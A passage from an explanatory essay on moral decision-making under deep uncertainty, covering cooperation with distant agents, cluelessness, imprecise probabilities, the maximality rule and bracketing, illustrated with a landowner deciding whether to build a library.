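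Humans are also the only species whose moral views we can study directly, and they all come from one planet. We can easily mistake our own opinions for what others would think after reflection. Oesterheld, for example, is tempted to assume that environmentalists would change their minds if they thought harder about the suffering of wild animals, but an environmentalist could equally assume that Oesterheld would change his if he spent more time admiring nature. In the wilderness example, the first assumption moves people from supporting V to opposing it, and the second does the reverse. If a third of the supporters would change sides on reflection, the weights become 0.2 for wilderness and 0.3 against it.

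The evidence may therefore be good enough for W but not for V. A large group with few opponents keeps its lead even if the estimates are well off, but when the balance is narrow, which side comes out ahead can depend on whose views one thinks would survive reflection. Better estimates may take a long time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosts Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of work on ECL that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

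Oesterheld's practical advice mostly does not require detailed estimates. He recommends promoting cooperation and moral reflection, and ensuring that wiser descendants take up ECL, since they will be better at finding out what distant agents value. This advice suits a wide range of partners, because money, knowledge and influence are useful for most goals. But it works only if partners who would welcome wiser and more capable descendants outweigh those who would not.

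## What should an agent do if the possibilities neither cancel nor can be estimated?

A landowner who can't tell whether distant beings on balance favour a library on her land still has to decide whether to build one. Moral philosophers have studied a similar difficulty with ordinary acts, which have effects over centuries that nobody can foresee. They call it *cluelessness*, the inability to say which of two acts has the better expected consequences. According to the unmanageability version of the symmetry objection, imagined punishers and rewarders leave people clueless.

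### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Stopping changes where both people are for the rest of the day, so they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, does different things and has different descendants. The difference between the two children's lives probably matters far more than helping one person across the road.

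These effects are unlikely to cancel. Suppose an act has a million unforeseen effects, each independent and equally likely to be good or bad by one unit. As in a random walk, their total will on average be about 800 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. But the total is as likely to be positive as negative, so its *expected* value is zero. Someone who goes by expected value can therefore ignore the unforeseen effects and help the old lady.

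Greaves's reason for treating the good and bad effects as equally likely resembles the dual-agent argument. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a "precise counterpart" in which *not* helping does, and she finds it intuitively clear that the two should get equal probability, which makes this a case of *simple cluelessness*. James Lenman objected in 2000 that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives conflicting answers. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true. Medical researchers, for example, usually start from a prior that favours no particular answer, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a test result.

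*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are specific reasons to think that one act has better unforeseen consequences, specific reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. The nets save children's lives, which may also change the size of the population. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. These arguments rest on different facts, so swapping the names of the acts doesn't turn one argument into the other. Greaves concludes that no plausible principle requires us to treat them as equally strong.

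### Which kind do imagined beings produce?

A being that rewards library builders for no reason seems to produce simple cluelessness, because its dual, which punishes them for no reason, is much like one of Greaves's precise counterparts. The match is imperfect because a distant being responds to the act itself, so its rule may be slightly simpler than the reverse rule. A few seconds' delay, by contrast, can change who is born whether it came from helping someone or from tying a shoelace, so that mechanism favours neither act. A person who has found no such difference in simplicity can reasonably treat the two possibilities as balanced.

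*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she thinks. The distinction might fail, for example, because simple cases become complex when people think harder about them. Helping the old lady might encourage onlookers to be kind, or make the helper late for someone who needs help more.

Agents with known motives often produce complex cluelessness. Possible future AIs are an example, because some would have a motive to reward haste and others to reward caution. To compare the two kinds, a person would need to know how common each is likely to be, how much each has to gain, and whether either would really reward anyone.

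Learning about distant agents' motives can make a decision easier or harder. If most of them value scientific knowledge and few oppose it, a person has reason to favor acts that advance it. But if what she learns gives her strong reasons on both sides, she can no longer assume that the possibilities cancel, and she may still be unable to estimate which side is stronger.

### Probabilities without exact values

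Many philosophers think that a person with thin or conflicting evidence shouldn't give each possibility one exact probability, but may instead have *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability assignments that her evidence leaves open. For example, *A note against the maximality rule*, a 2026 forum post, describes someone who gives a range of probabilities, from 0.45 to 0.65, to the claim that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. She need not think any number in that range is more likely to be correct than another.

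Expected values then have ranges too, and there may be no single act with the highest one. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) considers the *maximality rule* for such cases, under which an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every admissible probability.

Suppose one distant being would give the landowner a billion units for building a library, and another would take a billion from her for building it. The library costs her 100 units. She gives each being a probability anywhere from one to three in a million, and the two probabilities can vary independently.

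| Probability of the rewarder | Probability of the punisher | Expected value of building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | −2,100 |
| 2 in a million | 2 in a million | −100 |
| 3 in a million | 1 in a million | +1,900 |

Refraining has a value of 0, so building is better under some admissible probabilities and worse under others. The maximality rule therefore permits either. If the two beings were exactly equally probable, as they are according to the cancellation version, building would have a value of −100 however probable they were, and she should refrain.

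Better evidence can settle whether she should build. If it put the rewarder's probability between four and six in a million, building would be worth between 900 and 4,900 units, and she would have to build.

Knowing how the two probabilities are related could also settle the choice. Mogensen recounts an example from the philosopher James Joyce in which someone draws a coin from an urn where every biased coin is matched by one with the opposite bias. That person can know that each side has a probability of exactly one half without having any idea how biased the drawn coin is. Likewise, if the landowner knew that a rewarder and its dual were equally probable, she could refrain from building without knowing how probable either was. But if she knows only that neither being is more than twice as probable as the other, building is worth anywhere from −1,600 to +1,400, and the rule still permits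 both options.

This situation differs from a tie, in which adding one unit to either option would make it better than the other. Halving the cost of the library to 50 units only changes the range to between −2,050 and +1,950, and both options remain permissible. Greaves doubts that the maximality rule captures what is troubling about such cases, because it gives the same verdict for Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options, and hardly anybody minds choosing at random when the options are known to be equal. She tentatively prefers a view on which it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. This view may describe the discomfort better, but it doesn't help the landowner decide.

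### What is wrong with the maximality rule?

Mogensen claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out, not that it is correct. He describes a problem that Adam Elga raised. Somebody offers a person two bets in quick succession. One pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Suppose her probability for the claim runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Each bet then has an expected value of anywhere from −$7.50 to +$12.50, and the rule lets her refuse both, although she knows she is giving up a guaranteed $5.

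A more cautious rule avoids this result if she plans ahead. It tells her to pick the act whose lowest possible expected value is highest. In the library example she refrains, because building could have an expected value as low as −2,100. But suppose the beings reward and punish refraining instead. Refraining then has an expected value anywhere from −2,000 to +2,000, while building has an expected value of exactly −100, so the rule requires her to build. Her decision therefore depends on which act the imagined beings respond to. Mogensen rejects the rule on the more general ground that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely does not require it.

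The maximality rule can also permit an act that is not best on any admissible probability assignment. Suppose the landowner can build a library, plant a garden or leave the land empty, and she has only two admissible probability assignments. The library is worth 10 on the first and −10 on the second, the garden is worth −10 on the first and 10 on the second, and leaving the land empty is worth −1 on both. Neither the library nor the garden is better than leaving the land empty on both assignments, so the rule permits her to leave it empty. Yet she could toss a coin between the library and the garden, which is worth 0 on both assignments and so is better than leaving the land empty.

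Elliott Thornley used this kind of argument in the essay that won the Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition on cluelessness. Thornley argued that even people with imprecise probabilities can rule out acts that are not best on any of those probabilities, and then choose an act that is uniquely best on at least one. A judge quoted in *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) found the argument neat but thought this was very weak support for an act, since the same act may look terrible on other admissible probabilities. The argument also doesn't help the landowner choose between building and refraining, because each is best on some of the landowner's probabilities.

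Magnus Vinding objected that a single probability that favours the other act can change what the rule permits. If the rewarder's probability ran from three to five in a million, building would be worth anywhere from −100 to +3,900. Almost the whole range favours building, but the rule still permits refraining. Vinding proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Building scores 0.95 in the new case and −0.05 in the original one.

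A judge replied that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. In the original case, widening the rewarder's range from 1–3 to 1–4 in a million changes the score from −0.05 to +0.16 and reverses the recommendation. Vinding's formula helps when most of the range favours one act, but not when the two sides are closely matched.

### Do unknown considerations cancel?

The landowner has considered only two beings, and there may be many others that nobody has thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, focuses on this problem of *unawareness*, where many possible consequences of an act have not occurred to us, or have occurred to us only in vague outline. He argues that we should therefore give each act a range of values that covers every plausible way of filling in the missing details. For people who want to do good impartially,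 he thinks these ranges are so wide that no preference for one act over another is justified.

A common reply is that we should expect unknown considerations to cancel if we don't know which way they point. One critic of DiGiovanni imagines that Alice has two hidden piles of objects. She is right-handed, which may be a reason to think the right-hand pile is heavier, but English speakers tend to work from left to right, which may be a reason to think the left-hand pile is heavier. Neither reason seems stronger. The critic would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, but thinks it reasonable to expect no difference on average.

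Another participant suggested a test in which the wind blows a little dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who then bets, based only on the dust, that the first pile is lighter must have assumed that all the earlier reasons cancelled exactly. The library's cost of 100 units is like this dust, because it settles the decision only if the two beings balance. Betting on the dust seems harmless when the other reasons are weak hunches about Alice. It is harder to justify when they are strong arguments that could each outweigh the dust many times over.

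The critic doubts that there is a third state besides finding two cases equally strong and finding one stronger. DiGiovanni thinks there is, and people sometimes behave as if they were in it. Someone who can't choose between two careers seldom decides because one offers an extra dollar a year. If she had found them exactly equal before, the extra dollar should have settled her choice.

DiGiovanni also argues that the possibilities stop balancing as soon as we discover something new. If the landowner learns of a being that favours libraries, this should affect what she expects of the beings she hasn't yet thought of. A commenter on his 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, welcomed this as great news because it means we have some information about what we haven't yet discovered.

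Possibilities may balance beforehand even if a new discovery could upset that balance. The buyer of the joke-shop coin can reasonably give heads a probability of one half, then reasonably change her mind after the first toss. But the landowner has already made some discoveries, and she doesn't know how representative they are. DiGiovanni points out that people may be more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting. If a philosopher has imagined ten beings that reward elaborate acts and one that rewards doing nothing, her list may reflect what philosophers find interesting more than how distant beings behave. She can't simply extrapolate from it, but she also has no good reason to assume that everything missing from it cancels.

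### Ways of deciding anyway

She could act on her best guess. Building is better if the rewarder's probability exceeds the punisher's by more than one in ten million. If she guesses 2.2 in a million for the rewarder and 2 in a million for the punisher, she should build, since building gains her 100 units in expectation. This approach always gives an answer, and it would lead her to accept at least one of Elga's bets.

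But another guess, which her evidence supports just as well, may give the opposite answer. DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that rationality doesn't require such exact beliefs. The critic replies that people can have good reasons they can't state, as when mathematicians sense that a conjecture is true before anyone can prove it. But mathematicians can learn how good their instincts are, because they sometimes find a proof or a counterexample later, whereas nobody has ever found out whether a guess about beings in another universe was right.

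She could instead set aside what she can't estimate and decide by what is left, which philosophers call *bracketing*. The library's cost then decides the matter, so she should refrain. She should also refrain under the cancellation version, but bracketing doesn't require the beings to be equally probable.

However, the result depends on how she divides up the consequences. An author using the name Impartial Partially, who shared second place with Vinding, defended a version that first asks whether an act is better or worse for each person. If both beings would act on the landowner herself, nobody can say whether their combined effect on her is good or bad, so she can set it aside. But if the rewarder would help people in its own universe and the punisher would harm different people in another, building is clearly better in expectation for everyone in the first group and clearly worse for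 everyone in the second. She is clueless only about whether the benefits outweigh the harms, so considering people one at a time gives her nothing to set aside. A judge raised the same difficulty about donations for bednets, which seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

She could also fall back on ordinary norms, such as keeping promises, being honest and caring for people nearby. DiGiovanni's argument doesn't undermine these norms, because it concerns only impartial judgments about total consequences. If she has promised her neighbours a library, she should build it. Otherwise, she may do as she likes with her land.

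But ordinary morality depends on consequences too. In *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition*, a judge points out that any plausible moral view requires us to save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. The reason is presumably that saving two has better consequences, yet each child's life will have countless unforeseen effects. Anyone who relies on ordinary norms has to explain why the number of children saved counts and those later effects don't. One possible explanation is that people have a duty to the children in front of them that doesn't depend on what happens centuries later. That may be right, but it is a substantial moral claim that cluelessness alone doesn't establish.

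### The same problem without distant beings

A CDT agent that ignores every acausal threat still has to deal with the long-run effects of its acts. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. According to a 2018 estimate, the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. It seems obvious that the malaria charity does more good.

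Yet saving lives may also affect population size, economic growth and the pace of technological change, and through them the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a donation that saves one child does more harm than good in expectation if it also raises the probability of extinction by more than one in 10¹⁶. Mogensen thinks our evidence can't rule out effects of this size in either direction. The maximality rule then permits giving to either charity. He is inclined to believe the malaria charity is better, but admits he doesn't know how to defend this without understating our uncertainty.

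Some people suggest saving money until the evidence improves. But this gives more power to whoever spends it later, and their mistakes could then do more damage.

Greaves finds the same structure in decisions about going to war, choosing a career or having children. These decisions involve good reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people decide without much distress. She suggests that would-be donors may be worrying too much, or that their unease has some other source.

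DiGiovanni thinks everyday choices are different because a person who eats a sandwich understands roughly what it will do to her body and has eaten many sandwiches safely. The critic replies that nobody can measure what they are unaware of, even about sandwiches, and that forecasting gets gradually harder from dice to politics to the far future, with no point at which it becomes impossible. That seems right, but the evidence can still dwindle to almost nothing. A charity can at least count the nets it hands out and the children who survive, but the landowner will never observe anything that a fully acausal being does.
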